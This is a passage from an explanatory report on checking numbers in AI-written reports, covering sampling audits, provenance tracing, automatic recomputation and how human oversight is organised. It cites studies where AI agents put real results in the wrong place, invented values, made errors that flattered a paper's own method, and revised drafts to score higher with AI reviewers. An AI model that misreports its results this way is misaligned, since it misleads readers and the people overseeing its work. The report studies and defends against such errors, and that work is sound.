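The shortfall can be large. Suppose a report has 20 obvious errors and 20 plausible ones, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each plausible one. Two such reviewers would each find about 18 errors, with 13 in common. The formula gives a total of about 25, which would leave two errors unfound, but 17 remain, nearly all of them plausible. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found mostly the obvious errors, so their lists overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

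Two experts who both judge by eye are therefore a poor choice for this method. The method would probably work better if one read the table for oddities and the other looked up every number, since the same errors would be less likely to escape both. If the two reviewers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes, gives no estimate. This is a warning sign, because it often means that each is finding only a small part of the errors.

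### After the first error

Before she starts, the reviewer should decide what error rate she can accept, because finding an error may tempt her to relax the limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the numbers are wrong, she needs to check 59 of them and find no errors. If she does find an error, her next step depends on its cause.

She should first ask whether the same cause could have affected other numbers. If the model read a column in thousands as millions, or used an outdated version of a report, she should **check everything from that source**. The British standard suggests that auditors who find errors with a common feature examine all the items that share it. *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)* re-entered a tenth of its data and found an error rate of 9.6%. Four-fifths of the errors came from one psychiatric interview, whose scores staff had to copy from a 32-page form to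 a score sheet, so the team checked that interview for all the remaining patients.

If she can't find a shared cause, she should **widen the sample** rather than just correct the number. Auditors call a one-off error an anomaly, which IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the others. Without proof of that, she has to assume that the unchecked numbers contain errors at a similar rate. With one error, she needs 93 checks in total to support the same conclusion, and with two she needs 124.

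Extending the sample only after finding an error weakens the guarantee a little. Suppose a reviewer approves a table if 59 checks find no errors, and if they find one, she extends the sample to 93 and approves the table if there are no more. If exactly 5% of the numbers are wrong, she will approve the table 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. She can avoid this by starting with a larger sample or by using an "anytime-valid" method, which allows for repeated looks at the results.

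She should **reject the document** when widening the sample no longer makes sense. After a third error she would need 153 checks, so in a table of 200 numbers she might as well check everything or send it back. One fabricated number can be enough reason to reject it. A garbled digit may be a single slip, but a dizziness rate for a trial that never recorded dizziness means that the model filled a cell without data, and it may have filled others the same way. American auditors, likewise, ordinarily have to consider the implications more broadly when they discover fraud than when they discover an error.

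*Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling* (2016) simulated a rule of this kind for clinical trials, with a full inspection whenever a sample contained too many errors. It found that the rule could greatly reduce the workload while keeping data quality acceptable. More than half of the checks took place in the full inspections, on data whose samples had already failed.

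If the model returns a corrected table, the reviewer needs to draw a new random sample. The numbers she flagged will probably be right, but the model may not have corrected other errors, and it may have changed some numbers that were right before.

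## Tracing a number to its source and computing it again

A reviewer can easily look up a number that appears in a document. For example, she can compare a headache rate in a table with the rate in the trial report. But many machine-written numbers come from code written and run by an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files on its own. No document contains these numbers, and the reviewer has only the agent's files, which may hold thousands of results.

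**Provenance** is the record of which source, run and computation a number came from. For the 15% headache rate in the invented drug trial, it might list the file of patient records and state that the agent divided the number of patients with headaches in the medicine group by the total number of patients in that group. **Recomputation** means calculating the number again from the raw data and comparing the result with the reported number. The reviewer counts 18 headaches among the 120 patients in the medicine group, which gives 15%, but the table lists only 9 headaches for that group. This mismatch exposes the swapped group labels, which every consistency test had missed.

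A **presence test** is much weaker because it only checks whether the number appears anywhere in the files. The misattributed 7.5% passes because it is the placebo group's rate. With enough files, even an invented number will probably pass. There are only 1,000 three-decimal values from 0.000 to 0.999, so if the files contain 3,000 such values at random, any given value has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

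### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* examines follow-ups that nine AI agents each wrote to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers for integrity. The judge's individual findings suggest that these failures, which commentators tend to call fabrication, more often involved text that didn't match the code. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on that match, but only 1% of those on results typed directly into the code. One paper, for example, reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

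The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six appeared nowhere. After the researchers weighted for how they drew the sample, the misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper presented a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited a new method with the score of the older method it was compared against.

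The 81% may overstate how often agents misattributed a real result. When the researchers slightly altered the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files, so an invented number close to the real results would usually have matched too and been labeled "wrong source". In one case, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks like a coincidence. But the researchers describe only a few matches as that remote, so misattribution was probably common. The six missing numbers are not necessarily fabricated, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

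The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators, both members of the research team, agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they each labelled. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all to "wrong source".

A presence test caught only 5% to 13% of the unsupported numbers in these papers, depending on the sample, compared with 44% for the EduPanel experts.

### Context and decoys

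The study's alternative is a program that also compares words. For each number, it collects the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number, and compares the words in the entry's label and file name with the words in the paper. If the paper's context has *m* different words, the two contexts together have *n*, and they share *k*, the score is

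*k* / √(*mn*).

One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, well above the required 0.12. Another paper reported 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not confirm the number.

A number can still score highly by chance. If a file lists hundreds of entropies under nearly identical labels, almost any value will match an entry with a fitting label. The program therefore repeats the search with ten **decoys**, wrong numbers that differ from the real one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, up or down. For 0.8749, the decoys range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The program confirms the number only if it scores higher than all ten. A number that matches only by chance, as the decoys do, would outscore them all at most one time in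 11.

To test this, the researchers gave the program other altered values it had not used as decoys. It confirmed 1.3% of them, against 18.9% when it used the word score alone. On the hand-labelled numbers, however, the decoys did not make the confirmations more accurate, and they reduced the share of traceable numbers that the program confirmed from 60% to 49%. The decoys protect mainly against invented numbers that happen to be close to a real result.

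The full program confirmed 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of these (92%) were traceable. The improvement is real but smaller than 92% suggests, because 75% of all the labelled numbers were traceable. The other seven numbers it confirmed were among the 53 that were unsupported.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

After weighting, the program confirmed only 23% of the results. In a report with 200 results, it would confirm about 46 and leave 154 for a person to check. Most of those 154 would probably be fine, since 57% to 72% of the unconfirmed numbers were traceable.

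The program missed some of them because a sentence reported several numbers at once, so each number shared too few words with its own entry. It missed others because many similar values matched just as well as the correct one. Sometimes a line in a log scored higher than the correct entry.

A reviewer who treated every unconfirmed number as an error would reject 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the labelled sample, but also 80 of the 158 traceable ones. Her flags would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, lower than that of the EduPanel experts' flags. In whole papers she would reject an even larger share of the traceable numbers, because the researchers deliberately included many confirmed numbers in the sample.

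A language model can shorten the list of unconfirmed numbers, but its approval is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. The model and the program agreed in accepting 52 of the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable.

These percentages come from one set of papers with machine-readable result files, so they may not apply to a company that keeps its results in spreadsheets with headings such as "final_v2".

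### Writing a recipe for each number

The program in *Beyond fabrication* has to guess which result a sentence refers to. The agent that writes the sentence should have that information, so *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) makes the agent record how to calculate each number when writing it.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that changes an accuracy of 81.8% to 84.8% while revising a paper for the third time. The sentence still reads well, and few readers would find either figure surprising. A table two pages later still has the correct value, 81.8%.

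In their system, the agent puts an invisible tag after the number and writes a **recipe** for it: a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data, with a one-line description of what they calculate. Here the recipe would open the file of test results, select the tests that used 12 video frames, and divide the correct answers by the total. Whenever the agent edits the paper, a program runs the recipe again and applies three rules:

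1. The recipe's result must round to the printed number.
2. The recipe must read at least one data file from outside the paper's folder. Every file it reads must be unchanged since the writing session began, and written notes don't count as data. An agent therefore can't put 84.8 into a new file and cite that.
3. The recipe must not contain the printed number or do its own rounding. Otherwise a recipe that simply returned 84.8 would pass.

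A number without a recipe also fails. In the example, the recipe returns 81.8421, which does not round to 84.8. The program sends this value to the agent and instructs it to check that the recipe calculates what the sentence describes. If the recipe does, the agent must correct the number, not the recipe.

### How many errors recomputation found

To see what errors agents make on their own, Nguyen and Bagci had AI agents revise papers from ten research projects with public data. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers. Two AI models then checked a random 300 of these against the raw data without seeing any recipes. Both models classified 13 (about 4%) as wrong and 193 as correct. Their verdicts differed on nine. For each of the other 85, at least one model classified the number as not a result.

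The errors were mostly small. One agent printed a change of −3.05% as −3.0%. Another counted 48 successes in 200 attempts and reported 48 percentage points instead of 24. A plausibility check would probably miss mistakes like these.

Recomputation flagged 12 of the 13 errors (92%) and 24 of the 193 correct numbers (12%), a likelihood ratio of about 7. Many of the 24 false alarms involved poor records. In seven cases the recipe relied on a written note, and in four the number had no recipe. In eight, the recipe calculated the wrong quantity although the printed number was right.

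A search for stored values did much worse on the same sample, even though it compared labels as well as numbers. It found one of the 13 errors and flagged 22 correct numbers. The agents had calculated many new results from the raw data and recorded them only in the paper.

Two members of the research team also recomputed numbers by hand. One checked 122 and the other checked 50 of the same ones, and they agreed on 47. The first checker had passed six of the 13 errors that both models had found, three of them because this checker had accepted written comments in a results file as evidence. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, but the second checker and the AI models had not accepted the comments. Such comments can be out of date, and they may contain the same mistake as the paper, in which case comparing the two will not reveal it.

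Nguyen and Bagci therefore used the second checker's verdict wherever there was one. The table shows how the results depend on who decided which numbers were wrong. The AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read each finished paper and flagged numbers as wrong.

| Who decided what was wrong | Errors | Found by recomputation | Found by the AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| First human checker alone | 13 | 11 | 2 |
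| Both human checkers | 16 | 14 | 4 |

Recomputation far outperformed the AI auditor each time, but the auditor did better under other conditions. When the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had to give every number a probability of being wrong, it found 12 of the 16 errors, with fewer false alarms than recomputation. The researchers chose the probability cut-off for flagging errors after seeing the results, which may overstate the model's performance. Together, Opus and recomputation found all 16 errors.

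There may have been more than 16 errors. The human checkers looked at only 76 of the 169 numbers that had passed both recomputation and the two AI models. They found no errors in those, but four of the other 93 could still be wrong. If so, recomputation would have caught 14 of 20 errors.

### When the check runs

Agents that write papers often revise them to get a higher score from an AI reviewer. In a separate test, Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers and had three Claude models review the altered papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100. Two reviews of the same unchanged paper typically differed by 2 to 5 points. An agent that keeps whichever draft scores higher would therefore get almost no warning of the errors.

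The researchers conclude that the reviewers saw the errors but barely lowered their scores. However, they counted an error as seen even if the review only repeated the wrong number in its summary, which a reviewer could do without noticing the error. AI judges of integrity can also disagree. On 30 of the papers in *Beyond fabrication*, the original judge passed six and a second judge passed 12.

Nguyen and Bagci then compared ways of adding recomputation to the writing process. They planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, all in numbers that already had a working recipe. Of these errors, 96 made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised each draft once in response to a review.

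| Type of check | Planted errors left | Average steps per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 7.1 |
| Recomputation available if the agent asks for it | 71 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, without any check | 65 | 16.5 |
| AI audit of the finished draft | 3 | 14.0 |
| Automatic recomputation, with a message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic recomputation, with failed edits refused | 0 | 19.9 |
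| Numbers filled in directly from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

The optional tool left almost as many errors as having no check, even though it used the same code as the automatic versions and the agent's instructions explained it. All three automatic versions removed every error. Random refusals removed few errors, so the benefit came from the check rather than the interruption. The table's count of audit steps excludes the auditor's own work, which adds about 19 steps per paper.

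The program was bound to detect every planted error because each one contradicted a correct recipe, which makes the perfect scores less surprising. The experiment also showed that the agent then corrected the number instead of arguing or changing the recipe. Even when the researchers told it that the headline results must not get any weaker, it corrected all 96 flattering errors after receiving the program's messages.

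Results with the optional tool varied by model. Claude Haiku 5.5 left 20 of the 138 errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, though it revised only eight of the drafts. Both took five to six times as many steps as Sonnet. The researchers did not record whether the two models used the tool and did not test them without it, so the extra steps may explain the difference.

Automatic checking also led agents to add fewer results. They added about 31 new numbers per paper without the recipe rule and 10 to 13 with it. That may be a loss if the missing analyses were useful, but it leaves the reviewer fewer numbers to check.

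### What a matching recipe leaves undecided

Recomputation can show that a calculation gives the printed number, but not that it is the calculation the sentence describes. It missed two errors for this reason. In one, an agent wrote that there were 14 data series. The recipe also gave 14, but that count included two variants of other series, and the sentence was about distinct series, of which there were 12. The other error was a percentage calculated with a slightly different denominator from the one the sentence described.

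Mismatched definitions go undetected in the same way. A recipe that uses one rule for quartiles will reproduce the same quartile every time, even if the reader has a different rule in mind. If a program leaves out 12 of the 120 patients on the medicine and the recipe copies the program's method, both will give the same wrong rate.

The reviewer can compare the recipe's one-line description with the sentence, but reading the recipe first may mislead her. In an earlier round of the study, AI auditors who could read the recipes marked 40 numbers as wrong. A second audit, done without the recipes, reached a different verdict on 17 of them. In about ten of those, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a slightly different quantity. A human reviewer could avoid this by calculating the number from the sentence and the raw data before opening the recipe. That takes longer, so she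 would probably do it only for the numbers that matter most.

Recomputation also doesn't check whether the raw data are correct. The rule about unchanged files protects only against changes during the writing session. If an agent had invented the patient records a week earlier, the recomputed averages would still match the reported ones. The invented eye-trial datasets would therefore pass, and so would real measurements from a badly calibrated scale.

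Even sound data and correct calculations can mislead if the agent chooses which results to report. *Beyond fabrication* describes an earlier evaluation in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. A reviewer could recompute each of those results exactly, but would need the record of all the runs, including those the paper omits, to notice the problem.

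### How analysts check in practice

People often catch errors of meaning that rerunning the analysis would repeat. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people who analyse data at a software company check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables. In 39 of the 52 reviews, the answer contained an error.

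An analyst checking the AI's list of the five top-rated Nivea products looked through the original table and noticed a brand called "Nivea Men", which the AI had left out. Running the AI's code again would have produced the same incomplete list. Other analysts filtered the tables themselves to repeat some of the AI's steps, or traced a surprising value back through the code.

In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analyst started with the AI's procedure rather than the data. This is a natural way to find out what the AI did, but the analyst may then judge the result by expectations taken from that same procedure. Another question was how many items bought in November had been returned. "Items" meant different products, but the AI counted units. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, found that the result matched, and accepted it. A second analyst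 at first distrusted a table of flights, which was also wrong, but became more confident in it after comparing it with the AI's explanation, code and data.

Gu and colleagues do not report an overall catch rate. The analysts were probably more alert than usual, since they had just practised on a wrong answer and were explaining their thoughts to a researcher.

Scientists working on their own data seem to rely heavily on seeing the source. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists who study where cells lie in tissue as they used Claude Science, Anthropic's AI system for running scientific analyses. The researchers recorded participants consulting an image to check the AI's work 101 times and consulting its code 31 times. All ten said an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they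 couldn't see. Recomputation was so rare that the researchers dropped it as a category after finding two instances.

These biologists can trace a result to its source by looking at the original image. One of them suspected an error, compared the AI's output with the image and with an earlier analysis, and found that the AI was right. An image can show whether the AI has outlined a cell in the right place, but it is much less useful for checking an average over thousands of cells, which someone has to recalculate.

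People can also see the source and still draw the wrong conclusion. The AI had outlined the cells with an unsuitable method and marked some as unusually large. One participant decided that the tissue had big cells, yet in the questionnaire afterwards named large cells as a reason to question a result.

Hugie and colleagues did not check whether the analyses were correct, so their study can't establish which habits catch the most errors, but it does show how much work tracing can involve. The participant with the large cells wanted to see the outlines over the tissue image in a program that biologists commonly use. The AI's script for opening this view failed repeatedly, and the participant got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failure, in a session that allowed about an hour for the whole analysis.

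## Where human review belongs in an oversight process

After a program has traced and recomputed every number it can, someone still has to resolve the flags and decide whether to release the report. Laws and workplace rules often require a person to do this but seldom specify how.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits, so a language model that drafts an ordinary results table will often fall outside them. *Article 14* of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of "automation bias". For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical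 features, two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, this duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

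These articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, but they don't set a rate at which reviewers must catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. Awareness of this bias may not help much, since the EduPanel experts missed more than half of the planted errors despite a warning.

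Official guidance on AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes from a recorded consultation, has a similar gap. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them directly about scribes. Those 13 generally treat the machine's text as a draft until a clinician has checked it, and rely on this check as the main safeguard, but they describe the check differently. An Australasian information sheet requires the clinician to confirm that the notes are "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure. In a leaflet, an English hospital trust promises patients only that clinicians will "always review the notes".

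Some documents list errors to look for, such as "does" in place of "does not". Others require review but don't provide a method or any time for it. Yet when an NHS centre in south-west England tested several AI scribes, all made errors in their summaries, and their accuracy changed as suppliers updated the software.

Atiku calls this pattern a "drafting fiction" and argues that it is credible only if clinicians have the time and software to check the draft properly. Atiku coded the documents alone and didn't study clinicians at work, so the analysis doesn't measure how many errors clinicians catch.

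### The dispute over human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they do harm because people can't reliably do what the policies require. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the algorithm goes wrong, the employee who approved the output takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

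Much of the evidence on machine-written documents fits this argument. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, for example, caught only about a third of the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

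*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks what she needs to do the job, such as time, expertise, evidence or authority. Her signature is then poor evidence that anyone could have caught a mistake.

Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. Green would also require that the public be able to examine and reject the plan.

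Defenders of human review can reply that experiments leave out much of what people do at work. For example, a participant usually can't phone the nurse who recorded the data. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

People also have to decide what the numbers should measure. In the invented drug trial, someone must decide whether to count a headache that began before the first dose. Recomputation can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the reader wants to know. A headache rate measured in healthy 25-year-olds may be correct but of little use to a doctor whose patients are 80. Someone also has to judge how serious each error would be, since a wrong dose is more likely to kill a patient than a wrong count of participating hospitals.

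An organisation can stop asking people to find wrong digits by reading and still have them decide what a correct output would be. Most of the evidence against human review concerns the first task, and the best argument for it concerns the second. The organisation shouldn't assume that people judge definitions reliably, though, because one analyst in Gu and colleagues' study accepted a count of the wrong thing.

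### AI systems as reviewers

An organisation could also have a second AI system search for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether 11 AI reviewers, some of them versions of the same model, could find them. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93.

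All seven errors that went undetected were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the systems flagged the possibility that the researchers had left some out.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Roughly 44 per paper weren't about planted errors, and someone using it would have had to look into those too. Some of them may have been right, since the original papers had faults. The catch rates are also a little uncertain, because an AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

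In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker from GPT-5 and ran it on published AI research. Members of the team then examined all 316 possible errors it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). Starting from the AI's claim that something was wrong may have made them more inclined to agree. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

AI reviewers can do better on numbers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the strongest systems caught about 80% to 91% of numerical errors, such as swapped digits or a value in the abstract that differs slightly from the one in the main text.

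The AI agent Claude Code caught 42% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers when told only to write a referee report, and 91% when given detailed instructions on what to check. It wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts with the detailed instructions and none with the short ones, although it could have run scripts both times.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a smaller gain with two older open models. Telling them to compare the numbers and figures in a paper with each other raised the share of errors they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%. Current systems do far better. Without the instruction, and with only the text to read, one of the two older models caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and the other 1%, so an organisation needs to test the model it plans to use.

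Most of the numerical errors in these experiments contradicted something else in the paper, so we can't tell from the results how often an AI reviewer would catch a plausible number that agrees with the rest of it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also leaves out judgements about significance and missing controls, because those judgements have no clear right answer to score against.

### When checks miss the same errors

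A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two checks that each miss 20% of the errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, and 20% if they always miss the same ones. In general, if the checks miss shares *a* and *b* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With a correlation of 0.5, two checks that each miss 20% will together miss 12%.

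Seven out of 100 errors escaped all 11 of Litvak's reviewers. If the reviewers had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping them all. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while adding different models found many.

Two good systems can miss errors almost independently of each other. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Code with detailed instructions missed 9% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers, and Skepthical, a system the researchers built, missed 20%. The correlation between their misses was about 0.04, so together they would miss only about 2%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 45 errors.

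Agreement between similar systems can be misleading. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups that differed in their instructions, examples or output format. Each set-up matched the human coders' labels about 70% of the time. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, which differed from the human one. If the set-ups had made errors independently, we would expect all eight to be wrong on less than one question.

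Some of the human labels may be wrong, but probably not all 191. A reviewer who looked only at questions where the set-ups disagreed would see none of these 191 questions.

### A process for 1,000 numbers

Suppose a report contains 1,000 numbers, of which 40 are wrong. An expert reads every number for plausibility, and a program recomputes every number. A reviewer then opens the source of each number that either check flagged.

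All the rates in this example are assumptions. The plausibility reading catches 44% of wrong numbers and flags 10% of correct ones, as the EduPanel experts did. Recomputation catches 92% of wrong numbers and flags 12% of correct ones, the rates from *PaperAnchor*. The reviewer recognises 90% of the flagged errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the flagged correct numbers, two rates chosen only for illustration.

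If the two checks miss errors independently, the plausibility reading misses 22 of the 40 errors, and recomputation catches all but two of those. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In the first, the plausibility reading also misses every error that recomputation misses. In the second, there are 20 errors that neither check can catch, for example because the model used the wrong definition or the raw data were bad, and both checks catch the other 20 at their usual rates.

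| Stage | Errors left, independent misses | Errors left, shared misses | Errors left, half invisible | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility reading | 22 | 22 | 31 | 96 |
| Recomputation | 2 | 3 | 21 | 200 |
| Human review of the flags | 6 | 7 | 23 | 4 |

In the first two rows, the errors left are those that neither check has flagged yet. The last row gives the errors in the approved report. There are more of these because the reviewer approves some of the flagged errors. The final column of that row counts the correct numbers she rejects.

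If the misses are independent, the reviewer has to look up 238 numbers. At five minutes each, this takes her about 20 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. About one in six of the flagged numbers is wrong, compared with one in 25 in the whole report, and this higher error rate should also help her stay alert.

If the expert also misses every error that recomputation misses, only one more error goes unflagged than if their misses were independent, because recomputation catches most of the errors. Overlap matters much more when both checks are weak. If a second expert reading replaced the recomputation, the two readers would leave about 13 errors unflagged if their misses were independent and 22 if they missed the same errors.

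The plausibility reading adds little to recomputation. Even if the two checks miss errors independently, the reading flags only about 1.4 errors that recomputation would miss and creates 84 extra false alarms, or about 60 lookups for each additional error. If they miss the same errors, the reading catches no additional ones. An organisation with a working recomputation system could reasonably drop the full reading and spend the time elsewhere.

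The result depends heavily on how the reviewer handles the flags. If she recognised only a third of the flagged errors, as the physicians did with their AI drafts, 27 errors would remain even in the best case, although the two checks had flagged all but two. A flag should therefore stay in place until someone has found the correct value in the source, even if the number looks reasonable.

If half the errors are invisible to both checks, reviewing the flags more carefully won't help much. The reviewer can test for this by drawing 60 unflagged numbers at random and checking what each one means and where it came from. If half the errors are invisible and she recognises every error she draws, she has about an 80% chance of finding at least one, compared with 13% if no errors are invisible and the two checks miss errors independently.

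### Why unflagged cases need review

Some errors leave no trace in the material a program examines. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated what this means for SNAP, a large public programme that helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of their benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits, which could come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

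The simulation compared three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, an AI system compares the documents in each file and flags possible errors for staff to check. In the second, a statistical model ranks households by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest cases. In the third, which combines the two, staff check the AI's flags and then search unflagged cases, working through each group in order of risk.

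The AI can flag wages that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above the 6% limit, the AI's flags alone brought 19 below it, risk-based searches alone brought 25, and the combined method brought 26. Where risk-based searches and the combined method both succeeded, the risk-based searches typically cost about seven times as much.

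Massachusetts was still above the limit when staff who relied only on flags ran out of errors that the AI could detect, so more time for the flagged cases would not have helped. The District of Columbia stayed above the limit even with the combined method, partly because staff who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that case. Likewise, a flag on one number doesn't mean the others from the same source are correct.

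No state has tested this AI system. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace, that 80% of its flags mark real errors, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. When Chohlas-Wood assumed instead that the AI could also detect unreported information, reviewing only the flagged files was enough in all 27 places. The case for reviewing unflagged files therefore depends on how many errors the AI can't detect.

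The simulation may also overstate how well human reviewers correct errors. It assumes they have a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in each part of a case they search, whether or not the errors leave a trace. A reviewer reading the same file as the AI wouldn't see an undisclosed job either. She would have to contact the applicant or consult another record, which could take longer than the ten minutes the simulation allows.

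We know about unreported income in these cases because state auditors investigate a random sample of households each month, interviewing them again and collecting new information. The simulation used those audit results, so even this comparison of targeted methods depended on random checks with outside evidence.

### Dividing the work

Programs should run the consistency tests, trace each number and recompute it. These checks should run automatically, since the optional check in *PaperAnchor* removed hardly any errors. Similarly, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Code could download the papers a manuscript cited but never did. It caught 27% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47%.

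The program also needs a complete list of the numbers. Most of the errors that Skepthical's numerical checker missed were in statements it had never selected for checking. A simple script can list every number in a table, and a person can check the script's count against the table.

People should write down the definitions before the model writes the report. For the invented trial, these would cover which patients to include and when a headache counts as a side effect. The reviewer can then check each calculation against a written definition instead of inferring afterwards which one the model used. For the few numbers that matter most, she can also estimate the values before seeing them.

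After the programs have run, the reviewer needs to check the flagged numbers against the sources, check a random sample of the unflagged numbers, and look in the trial's records for side effects that the report omits. The reviewer also has to judge whether the sources are good enough and whether the results support the report's conclusions.

AI systems can help with some of these judgements. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged a paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million, apparently using what the model had learned in training. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers labelled 86, with 62 on both lists. The division of labour may therefore change as models improve, but an organisation should test the new arrangement with planted errors before relying on it.

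The rule that decides which numbers reach a person needs testing too. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, referring an answer to a person if a confidence score was below 0.99. The set-ups were about equally accurate, but the rule would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of their answers to review (from about 11 to almost 500 out of 1,200). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

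A manager should work out how long the review will take before asking the reviewer to sign. In the example with 1,000 numbers, checking the 238 flagged numbers and a random sample of 60 would take about 25 hours. If the reviewer has only an afternoon, shortening the report would be better than having her approve numbers she hasn't checked.

The reviewer also needs the authority to send the report back without proving that every doubtful number is wrong. If the model can't provide a source for a number, that should be reason enough to remove it. Software can hold back the report until she has dealt with every flag, much as Ontario's privacy commissioner wants AI scribes to block unreviewed notes. Her approval should state which numbers she looked up, how she chose them and how many were wrong, so that a later reader doesn't mistake a check of 298 numbers for a check of 1,000.
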